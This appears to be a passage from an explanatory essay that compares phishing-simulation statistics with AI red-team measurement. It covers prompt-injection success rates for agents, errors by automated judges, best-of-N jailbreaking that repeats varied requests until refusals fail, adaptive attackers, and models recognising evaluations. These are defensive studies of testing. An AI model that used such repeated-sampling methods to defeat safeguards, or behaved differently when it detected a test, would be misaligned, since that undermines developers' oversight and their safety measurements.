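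The groups are also hard to compare because they differ in size. The control group had 462 people, or about 24 per template, while each trained group had more than 300 per template. With more recipients, both the first click and the first report tend to come sooner. The index also depends on only those two events. One false click by a scanner hardly changes a click rate based on thousands of emails, but if it comes before the first report, it turns a success into a failure on the index. The index is undefined in the worst case, when people click and nobody reports.

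Even when the report came first, the median lead was only about 30 minutes. Rozema and Davis conclude that an organisation would probably need an automatic response to use that time. Early warning also depends on the attacker sending the same email to many people, because if only one accountant receives it, no colleague can report it first.

### How far an AI agent goes

AI agents can also stop partway. WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for web agents, records separately whether an agent is diverted from the user's task and whether it completes the attacker's goal. According to the summary in *AgentDrift* (2026), attacks diverted agents in 17 to 86 percent of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in at most 16 percent. The gap is reassuring only if the agents stopped because they noticed something wrong. If they lacked the skill to finish, a more capable agent might do more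 damage.

The most reliable way to tell whether an agent has completed the attacker's goal is to check what changed. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight web agents on nine simulated websites. Software recorded whether the agent clicked a button the attacker had planted and, separately, whether the website ended up in the state the attacker wanted. If the agent changed a setting but changed it back before finishing, the attack did not count as a success. By this standard, the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded 20.4 percent of the time. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 61.9 to 44.4 percent, a harm the attack success rate doesn't include.

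A strict check can miss failures too. AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used for its hijacking tests, requires the agent to carry out the attacker's instruction exactly. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that an agent passes the test if it tries to send the attacker money but picks the wrong account. In the same work, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but it often put off financial actions when the instructions were incomplete, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. The original zero may be accurate for an agent that hesitates the same way in real use, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise an injection.

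As in CAISI's tests, the rate depends on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) distinguishes attacks that only affect the agent's answer from attacks that change something in an application. With up to 64 attempts per task, attacks on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57 percent of tasks of the first kind and 7.90 percent of the second. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43 and 28.52 percent.

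### Errors by the judge

Software can check whether an agent has sent an email, but checking whether a chatbot's answer breaks the rules is harder. A judge's verdict on a chatbot's answer is therefore more likely to differ from what Chouldechova and colleagues call the true success criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether the answer violates the developer's policy.

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it correctly counts as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly counts as failures. The rate it produces is, on average,

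$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

If 1 percent of attacks succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, the observed success rate is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288, or about 2.9 percent. In 10,000 attacks, the judge correctly labels 90 of the 100 real successes but also labels 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes, so more than two thirds of the attacks it counts as successes actually failed.

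This judge would report a failure rate of 2 percent for a model that never failed. It would also understate progress. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5 percent, the observed rate would fall only from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. At high rates the judge understates the true rate, because missed successes outnumber false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the crossover point, which for this judge is a true rate of about 17 percent.

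Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It rearranges the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the numbers above, this gives 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1 percent. In practice, the tester has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled. When failures are rare, even a small error in these estimates matters. With an estimated specificity of 99 percent instead of 98, the corrected rate would be 2.1 percent, and at 97 percent it would be negative. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point would take about 750 labelled examples of failed attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction can magnify the bias if the judge is weak and the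 labelled sample doesn't reflect the judge's error rates on the model being tested.

Those error rates vary between models. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the outputs from each, yet the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent. On the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failed ones. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a harmless style of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

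*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models. The judges often did little better than chance. One was right 45 percent of the time on one model's answers to harmful requests sent without a jailbreak.

The title overstates how bad judges are in general. To save labelling costs, the researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' specificity across a whole red-team exercise should be much better than a coin flip. The finding is still a serious problem for attack success rates, because the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes.

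False alarms by the judge are the biggest problem for attacks that generate many answers and stop at the first one flagged. A judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 of them, if its errors are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

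Even when a verdict is correct, the attacker may not have got anything useful. The people who labelled these answers scored whether the model was willing to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. That is a reasonable test of whether a jailbreak has overcome the model's training, but as a measure of danger it is closer to counting clicks on a phishing email than to counting stolen passwords.

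### Model failure and system failure

An attack can fail even when the model does what the attacker wants, because the system around the model may filter the injected text, ask the user for confirmation or deny the agent permission to act. Huang and colleagues therefore say their results describe the whole agent set-up, including its prompt and available actions, rather than the model alone.

*Prismata* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. It tests a protective layer for web agents that can remove or downgrade injected content. On average, attacks succeeded 85.5 percent of the time without the layer and 0.7 percent with it. *ceLLMate* (2025) separates the two kinds of failure more completely by replacing the agent with a script that carried out the attacker's steps directly, as if the model had been fully hijacked. The permission layer blocked all 12 attacks, so the system's failure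 rate was zero even though the model's was in effect 100 percent.

That result covers a narrow case. The user's tasks were to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, while the attacker wanted to create an access token. It is easy to forbid creating tokens without interfering with comments or upvotes. But an agent that has to send emails for its user needs permission to send them, and an attacker can exploit that permission.

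For this reason, testers can't simply multiply the two rates. If a model follows 20 percent of injections and the permissions block 95 percent of the resulting actions, the system fails 1 percent of the time. But if attackers learn to ask only for actions the permissions allow, the rate could rise towards 20 percent with no change in the model or its safeguards. A developer who publishes only the 1 percent doesn't warn customers of this or tell them what to expect if they use the same model with looser permissions.

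UC San Diego Health's click rates, by contrast, describe the employees alone, because its test emails bypassed the filter.

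## Repeated attempts and rare failures

Most click rates and attack success rates describe a single attempt, but real attackers keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The attacker gets nothing only if all $k$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

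$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Even when the click rate is low, an attacker who emails many employees is likely to get at least one click. UC San Diego Health's least effective lure caught 1.82 percent of recipients. At that rate, a criminal who emailed 100 employees would get at least one click 84 percent of the time. A company that meets a 2 percent target for its click rate faces about the same risk if the attacker needs only one click.

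### Eight emails to each employee

The same thing happens when one person receives many emails. At the hospital, Ho and colleagues found that 9.7 percent of staff had failed at least one test after one month and 56 percent after eight. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, people clicked on only 5.67 percent of the emails, but 32.1 percent of people clicked at least once across eight emails.

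Both totals are lower than the formula predicts. For the hospital, multiplying each lure's recipients by its click rate gives about 18,790 clicks on 147,901 emails, or 12.7 percent. The 19,789 employees received an average of about 7.5 emails each, since not everyone received all eight. The formula predicts that 1 − 0.873^7.5, or 64 percent, of them would fail at least once. For the company, 6,680 clicks on 117,864 emails give a click rate of 5.67 percent, so the formula predicts 1 − 0.9433^8, or 37 percent.

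| | Hospital, predicted | Hospital, actual | Company, predicted | Company, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked at least once | 64% | 56% | 37% | 32.1% |
| Clicked at least twice | 24% | 25.9% | 7% | 9.8% |
| Clicked at least three times | 6% | 9.8% | | |
| Clicked at least four times | 1% | 3.5% | | |

Fewer people clicked than the formula predicts, but more of them clicked repeatedly. The predicted and actual numbers of clicks are the same, so the actual clicks must be concentrated among fewer people.

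When some staff click more often than others, fewer people click at least once than the average rate would suggest. Suppose half the staff click on 2 percent of phishing emails and the other half on 20 percent, for an average of 11 percent. If everyone clicked at the average rate, 61 percent would click at least once in eight emails. With the two different rates, 15 percent of the first half and 83 percent of the second would, or 49 percent overall. The share is lower because many of the later clicks come from people who have already clicked.

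Some of the clustering at the company came from the study's design. A third of the participants saw no warnings on the simulated emails. They clicked on about 10 percent of the emails and made 3,964 of the 6,680 clicks. The other participants saw warnings and clicked on about 3.5 percent. Applying the formula to each group separately lowers the prediction from 37 to 35 percent, which accounts for roughly two of the five points. The remaining gap must come from other differences between people, such as their jobs and habits, or from the effects of earlier failures.

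Some lures at the hospital also worked better than others. Using each lure's own click rate instead of the average raises the prediction slightly, to 65 percent, so the clustering is a little stronger than it appears in the table.

A security manager at the hospital who knew only that 9.7 percent had clicked in the first month could have used the formula to correctly predict the eight-month total of 56 percent, but only by luck. The later lures were more effective on average than the first month's, which raised the total, and clustering lowered it by about as much.

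Clustering also makes the monthly count of first-time failures, a common statistic, misleading. The count tends to drop even when nobody learns anything, because the people most likely to click have already done so.

### One average, two different models

Suppose a red team tries a jailbreak once on each of many harmful requests, and it works 5 percent of the time. If the jailbreak has a 5 percent chance of working on every request, ten tries per request will succeed at least once on about 40 percent of them. But if it works half the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, ten tries per request will succeed on only about 10 percent, and further tries will add almost no new successes.

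The two models have the same single-try success rate but need different repairs. The first is slightly vulnerable on every request, while the second is vulnerable only on some, so its developer can look for what those requests have in common.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its published report on the model's testing, describes an automated attacker that made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of several scenarios. Some scenarios involved coding, and in others the agent operated a computer through its screen.

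| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | About 9 of 14 |
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | About 27 of 40 |

The success rates per attempt are almost identical, yet the attacker broke 7 percent of the computer-use scenarios but 33 percent of the coding ones. All of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario.

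Clustering matters more as the number of tries grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate was 4.7 percent for a single strong attack, 33.6 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for 100. The independence formula gives 38 percent for ten attempts, fairly close to the observed rate, but 99 percent for 100, which is far too high.

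Even so, a low success rate per attempt does little to protect against a persistent attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that success rates in the large hijacking contest CAISI described ranged from 0.5 percent per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model received an equal share of the attempts, even the 0.5 percent rate meant about a hundred successes.

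Newer models are much harder to hijack. On an external benchmark in Anthropic's system card, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0 percent of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 percent with 15. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

### From one try to ten thousand

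In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that repeated attempts can get past a model's refusals. Their program repeated each of 159 harmful requests with small random changes until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached its limit on attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 percent of the requests when each was asked once without changes, 41 percent with up to 100 varied attempts, and 78 percent with up to 10,000. The researchers read every answer that their automated judge flagged as harmful, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

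Chance played a large part. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful input again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20 percent of the time. They also found that the success rate rose along a regular curve, close to a power law:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates, after up to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

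This curve is surprising because any single request should follow the independence formula, which rises much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained it using the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Each request did follow the formula, but the chance of success per attempt differed enormously between requests. After many attempts, most of the requests that have not yet succeeded have a tiny chance per attempt, so the curve rises more slowly. This is the same clustering as among hospital staff.

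The average failure rate across a set of requests can fall much more slowly than the rate for a single request. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 37 percent chance of failing every time in 100 attempts, but almost no chance of failing every time in 1,000. If a whole set of requests follows a power law with $b = 0.3$, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 only halves the share that have never succeeded. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, one exception was a small version of Llama 3, which broke faster than a power law predicts because none of the requests were very hard to get past it.

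A tester can use the spread between requests to predict the result of a longer attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made $n$ attempts at each request, fitted a distribution to the individual success rates and extrapolated to $N$ attempts:

$$\text{success}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1 - \text{success}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

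The constant $\alpha$ comes from the fitted distribution and is small when many requests are very hard to break. If 100 attempts per request break 60 percent of the requests and $\alpha$ is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts should break about half of the remaining 40 percent, bringing the total to 80 percent. Predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

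Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Hughes and colleagues' method did worse than another method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Ranking the two by their single-try success rates would therefore give the wrong order for any attacker willing to try 15 times.

These curves are less certain to hold over very long attacks. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so the curve isn't a true power law. In Biroli's model, resistance eventually breaks down faster than a fixed exponent implies. That fits the results of Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts were consistently too low for the models they broke most often. Biroli's experiments used only small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

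The measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent unchanged requests many times. The success rate was 100 percent when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 50 percent when another model assessed the answers. Their informal reading suggested 42 percent. By any of these counts, one refusal is poor evidence that the model will refuse the same request next time.

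### Forecasting failures that the test never showed

A developer might test a thousand queries before releasing a model that will answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would go wrong at the larger scale, even when nothing had gone wrong in the test.

Their method relies on what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal almost every time may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. A pass or fail mark doesn't show this chance, but a developer can estimate it by sampling many answers. For a specific piece of text, the developer can calculate the probability directly from the model's internal probabilities.

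The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ for every query in the test, and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the scale of the deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. The line implies that $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

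For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied $-\log_{10} p$ by three quarters, from 4 to 3. The next tenfold increase reduces it to 2.25, a probability of about 1 in 180, and the one after that reduces it to about 1.69, or about 1 in 49. A developer who has seen nothing worse than 1 in 1,000 should therefore expect a query with about a 2 percent chance of success among the first 100,000.

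Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all test sizes. But the average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

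The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so these forecasts tended to err high, which is the better direction for error when deciding whether to release a model.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact piece of text, which takes little compute to calculate but is less realistic than counting any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

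They also forecast the overall risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets a single response. They used the independence formula with a different probability for each query, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. This risk could be high even when no single query was likely to get a bad answer, because many tiny probabilities added up.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line across six factors of ten, twice as many as Jones and colleagues checked. They think this should work, but a forecast that far beyond the data can be badly wrong when the line is fitted to only ten points.

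Later work has reduced the computation needed to estimate each query's risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30 percent of 7,725 queries to predict how likely the remaining 70 percent were to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions matched the results well. The queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If paraphrases of the same original appeared in both groups, the test was easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

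### What zero failures shows

When a test finds no failures at all, the simplest way to interpret it is the rule of three. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Zero failures in $n$ trials therefore rules out failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than one time in 20.

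AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on none of them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57 percent, or one in 174, by the exact calculation.

The rule also applies to Anthropic's tests of browser agents running Opus 5, which recorded zero failures in 129 scenarios with the company's strongest safeguards on. For that many scenarios, the rule gives an upper limit of about 2.3 percent on the failure rate. A system that failed in one scenario in 1,000 would pass this test 88 percent of the time.

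Each scenario allowed ten attempts, so one could also count 1,290 trials and get a limit of 0.23 percent. Counting scenarios is more cautious, because attempts at the same scenario may not be independent. Without the safeguards, the roughly 48 successful attempts against Opus 5 all came from 11 scenarios.

Prompts in a test set can cluster too, because authors often write many versions of the same request. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Bandana Kaur recommends a standard correction from survey statistics. If the prompts come in families of size $m$, and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

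$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The limit from the rule of three then roughly doubles, to 1.1 percent. This is a rough guide, and Kaur advises modelling the clusters directly when they matter.

A published result for Claude 2 shows why it matters whether a failure rate counts prompts or answers. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2 percent, had produced a harmful answer. Users receive answers, though, and the rate among the 1,640 answers can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many were harmful.

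### How much a clean test should change a belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur instead examines how far a clean test should shift someone's belief that a model is safe.

Suppose a model is either risky, with failure rate $p_u$, or acceptable, with a lower rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For zero failures in $n$ independent trials, it is

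$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{(1-p_u)^n}{(1-p_s)^n} = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A $\Lambda_0$ of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a value near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

Kaur's main example compares a failure rate of 0.1 percent with one of 0.05 percent. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the likelihood ratio $\Lambda_0$ is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be risky or acceptable should then lower the chance that it is risky from 50 percent to 44. Even if an acceptable model never failed, the ratio would be 0.59, so the result isn't weak just because the two rates are close.

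To find out how many prompts a tester needs, choose the largest acceptable ratio, $\tau$, and require $\Lambda_0 \le \tau$. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality when dividing by a negative number, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

where $r = p_s/p_u$. The number of prompts is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a failure that is ten times as rare takes a test ten times as large. The table assumes that the acceptable model fails half as often as the risky one, and that the tester starts from 50 percent.

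| Failure rate of the risky model | Chance that the model is risky after 520 clean results | Clean results needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 46,049 |

A set of 520 prompts therefore provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur argues on this basis that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether go too far.

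The right value of $\tau$ depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, $\tau$ should be 0.01. The tester then needs 915 clean results for a failure rate of 1 percent and about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01 percent. For even rarer failures, no practical set of prompts is large enough, and the developer needs other kinds of evidence.

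Whether a single failure counts for or against a model depends on the failure rates being compared. If a risky model fails 0.1 percent of the time and an acceptable one 0.05 percent, one failure in 520 attempts multiplies the odds that the model is risky by 1.54. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, the tester should expect about five failures from the risky model and two or three from the acceptable one, so seeing only one is evidence that the model is acceptable.

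This affects how to read Kaur's claim that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the risky model's failure rate is above about 0.13 percent. The calculation is right, but above about 0.27 percent both results favour the acceptable model. The clean result outweighs a failure that favours the risky model only when the rate is between those two figures.

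### Attacks that beat every model

The same reasoning applies to attacks far more powerful than a fixed list of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the probability that such an attack succeeds against a risky model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$ if the attack fails and $q_1/q_0$ if it succeeds.

When the two probabilities are equal, both ratios are 1. So if an attack beats 90 percent of risky models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, neither its success nor its failure helps the tester tell which kind of model is being tested. A success still proves that someone can break the model, but not that this model is worse than another.

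The hospital's vacation email, the most effective lure, is a close equivalent. On average, 30.8 percent of staff in the trained groups clicked on it, compared with 31.0 percent of untrained staff, so it was one of the least useful lures for distinguishing trained staff from untrained staff.

An attack that distinguishes well between risky and acceptable models is much more informative. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds against 90 percent of risky models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a single failed attack cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts and a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. If the attack instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, even five failed attacks would provide less evidence than the single failed attack in the original example.

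An attack's success rate alone doesn't measure how well the attack discriminates. To estimate $q_1$, a red team can run the same attack on a model known to have the weakness, just as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample known to be positive. Developers often build such models, but Kaur says they almost never report the results of these checks. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

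### When the attacker adapts

These calculations assume that trials are independent, and applying them to deployment also requires that the mix of attacks stay the same. An attacker who learns from each attempt violates both assumptions.

Clustering makes the independence formula's estimate too high, but an attacker's learning can make it far too low. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point with every try, because they learn from each refusal what to change. Their chance of at least one success in ten tries is 43 percent, while the formula, using the 1 percent from the first try, gives less than 10 percent.

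Testers should also count attempts differently when the attacker learns from them. If an expert makes 100 attempts and adjusts each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first person tried. A red team that reports those 100 failed attempts as 100 separate trials greatly overstates its evidence, although one failed campaign by a skilled attacker may be stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts.

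Many copies of a model also fail together. Anthropic notes that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. If 1 percent of such emails worked, and each of those worked on every copy, an email sent to 1,000 agents would have a 99 percent chance of compromising none of them and a 1 percent chance of compromising all of them. If the agents failed independently, the email would compromise about ten of them almost every time. The average is ten in both cases, but a company could probably recover more easily from losing ten agents than from losing all 1,000.

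The assumption of a fixed mix of attacks is just as fragile. An attacker who discovers which type works best can use only that type, and the failure rate then rises from the weighted average to the rate for that type. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the average was 0.54 percent, but about 7.5 percent of attempts succeeded in the only scenario where any did. An attacker who could always choose that scenario would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The attacker may also find a type that the test left out, as CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. Neither the rule of three nor a larger set of the old prompts protects against that.

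Some tests may overstate the danger. Anthropic let its attacker practise on the test scenarios themselves and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and every failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only attackers who don't adapt, and that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the queries the model receives. The developer could then watch the highest elicitation probability rise and step in before the first serious failure. This would work best against attackers who change their methods gradually. An attacker with an entirely new method may succeed before the forecast includes any queries that use it.

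## What happens when the target recognises a test

An employee who realises that a phishing email comes from the company's own IT department will probably not click the link, but might still click on a criminal's email the next day. The test then underestimates how often people would click in reality, even if its mix of attacks is perfect. Something similar can happen when an AI model works out that the inbox or website in front of it is fake.

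### How staff spot a simulated attack

The most obvious clue to a test is that the employer has told staff to expect one. Ho and colleagues report that staff at UC San Diego Health knew the hospital ran phishing tests, but not when. The hospital sent each month's emails on roughly one day and held no debriefing afterwards, apart from the training pages that appeared when people in the trained groups clicked. Employees in the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied also knew about the tests. The researchers sent the emails at random times of the month to make them harder to predict, and they left out the IT security department and anyone else who knew what was coming.

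People may also remember an email from an earlier test. Some of the NIST staff who got the same parcel notice three times may have remembered it as an exercise. At UC San Diego Health, one of the four tracks received the DocuSign email twice, in months 2 and 8. Ho and colleagues ran their statistical models with and without the second mailing, and the results did not change.

Colleagues can also warn each other. The hospital sent up to four different emails in the same month, so a warning about one email often wouldn't have matched the one a colleague received. But a general warning that a phishing test was under way that day would have alerted everybody, whichever email they received. Tóth and colleagues timed their emails at random, which gives some protection against general warnings.

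Technical marks are harder to hide. The hospital's mail filter let the simulations through based on their web domains and content. An employee who noticed one of those domains in a link could recognise later tests that used it, whatever their story or timing.

Training pages also show staff what a test looks like. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, the page told people they had failed an exercise run by their own organisation and pointed out the clues in that email. At UC San Diego Health, the trained groups also learned that the email had been a simulation, but the control group did not.

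Recognising tests could affect the comparison between the groups. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8 percent of the control group clicked, 1.7 percentage points more than the trained staff. The gap would be the same if the training pages had taught one in eight of the people who would otherwise have clicked to recognise the hospital's tests, and had taught nobody anything about real phishing. But some clues that reveal a test, such as an odd sender address, also reveal real phishing, so part of that learning would be useful.

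The hospital recorded whether each employee viewed the email, clicked and finished the training, and how long they spent on the page. Tóth and colleagues' platform recorded clicks, downloads and submitted forms. Neither set of records shows who suspected a test, so although the precautions probably reduced recognition, we can't tell how much remained.

The click rates set a loose limit on how many people recognised each email as a test. If nobody clicks on an email they know to be a test, at least 31 percent of the control group failed to recognise the vacation email. In the same group, 1.6 percent clicked on the Outlook password email, so anywhere from none to 98 percent could have recognised it. Account warnings appeared in the tests at the hospital, at the companies Tóth and colleagues studied and at the 36 organisations in Braun and colleagues' study, so staff may have come to associate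 such warnings with tests. This could be another reason the warnings drew few clicks.

A company could find out more by asking a random sample of recipients what they thought of the email before telling them it was a test. If it asks afterwards, some will say they knew all along.

### Mistaking a test for an attack, or an attack for a test

If an employee mistakes a simulated phishing email for a real one, the measurement is still valid because the employee responds as they would to a criminal's email.

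A target can also make the opposite error and mistake a real attack for a test. This doesn't distort test results, but it can make the target careless. An employee who thinks IT is testing everyone again may not bother to report the email, or may click out of curiosity because failing a test seems harmless. UC San Diego Health had assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment, which was fair but also means that clicking on a supposed test has little consequence. Lain and colleagues suspect that exercises with training pages can also create a false sense of security.

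Staff who mistake a real attack for a phishing test pose limited danger, because they should respond to both in the same way, by not clicking and by reporting the email. But a hacking exercise requires an AI model to break into computers, so if the model mistakes a real company's computers for part of the exercise, doing the task well causes real harm.

### What partial awareness does to a failure rate

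Let $a$ be the share of staff who recognise the test, $c$ the share of those people who click anyway, and $u$ the click rate among everyone else. The test rate is

$$T = ac + (1-a)u$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees recognise the test and do not click, while 15 percent of the other 700 do. The test records 105 clicks, or 10.5 percent, although the click rate among unaware staff is 15 percent.

To get the real failure rate, the tester also needs to know how the 300 would treat real phishing. If $g$ is the share of them who would click on it, the real rate is $ag + (1-a)u$, and the difference between the real rate and the test rate is

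$$R - T = a(g - c)$$

Suppose 1,000 employees receive a simulated phishing email, 300 recognise the test and don't click, and 105 of the other 700 click. The measured rate is 10.5 percent. If the 300 would click on a real attack as often as the others, the real rate is 15 percent and the test understates it by 4.5 points. But people who spot tests may be good at spotting phishing in general. If only 5 percent of the 300 would click on a real attack, the real rate is 12 percent and the test understates it by 1.5 points. Dividing 10.5 by 0.7 to correct for awareness would still give 15 percent, which is too high in this second case.

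Growing awareness of tests can also produce a false trend. Suppose staff would click on 15 percent of real phishing emails, but those who recognise a test never click on it. If the share who recognise the test grows from 10 to 40 percent over a year, the test click rate falls from 13.5 to 9 percent. The company would report that failures had dropped by a third, even though its staff were as vulnerable as before.

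The formula applies unchanged to AI models. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test, $g$ equals $c$ and the error is zero, even if it recognises every test. If recognition makes the model fail more often, the test overstates the real failure rate.

### Whether models can tell tests from real use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attempt to measure this ability, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

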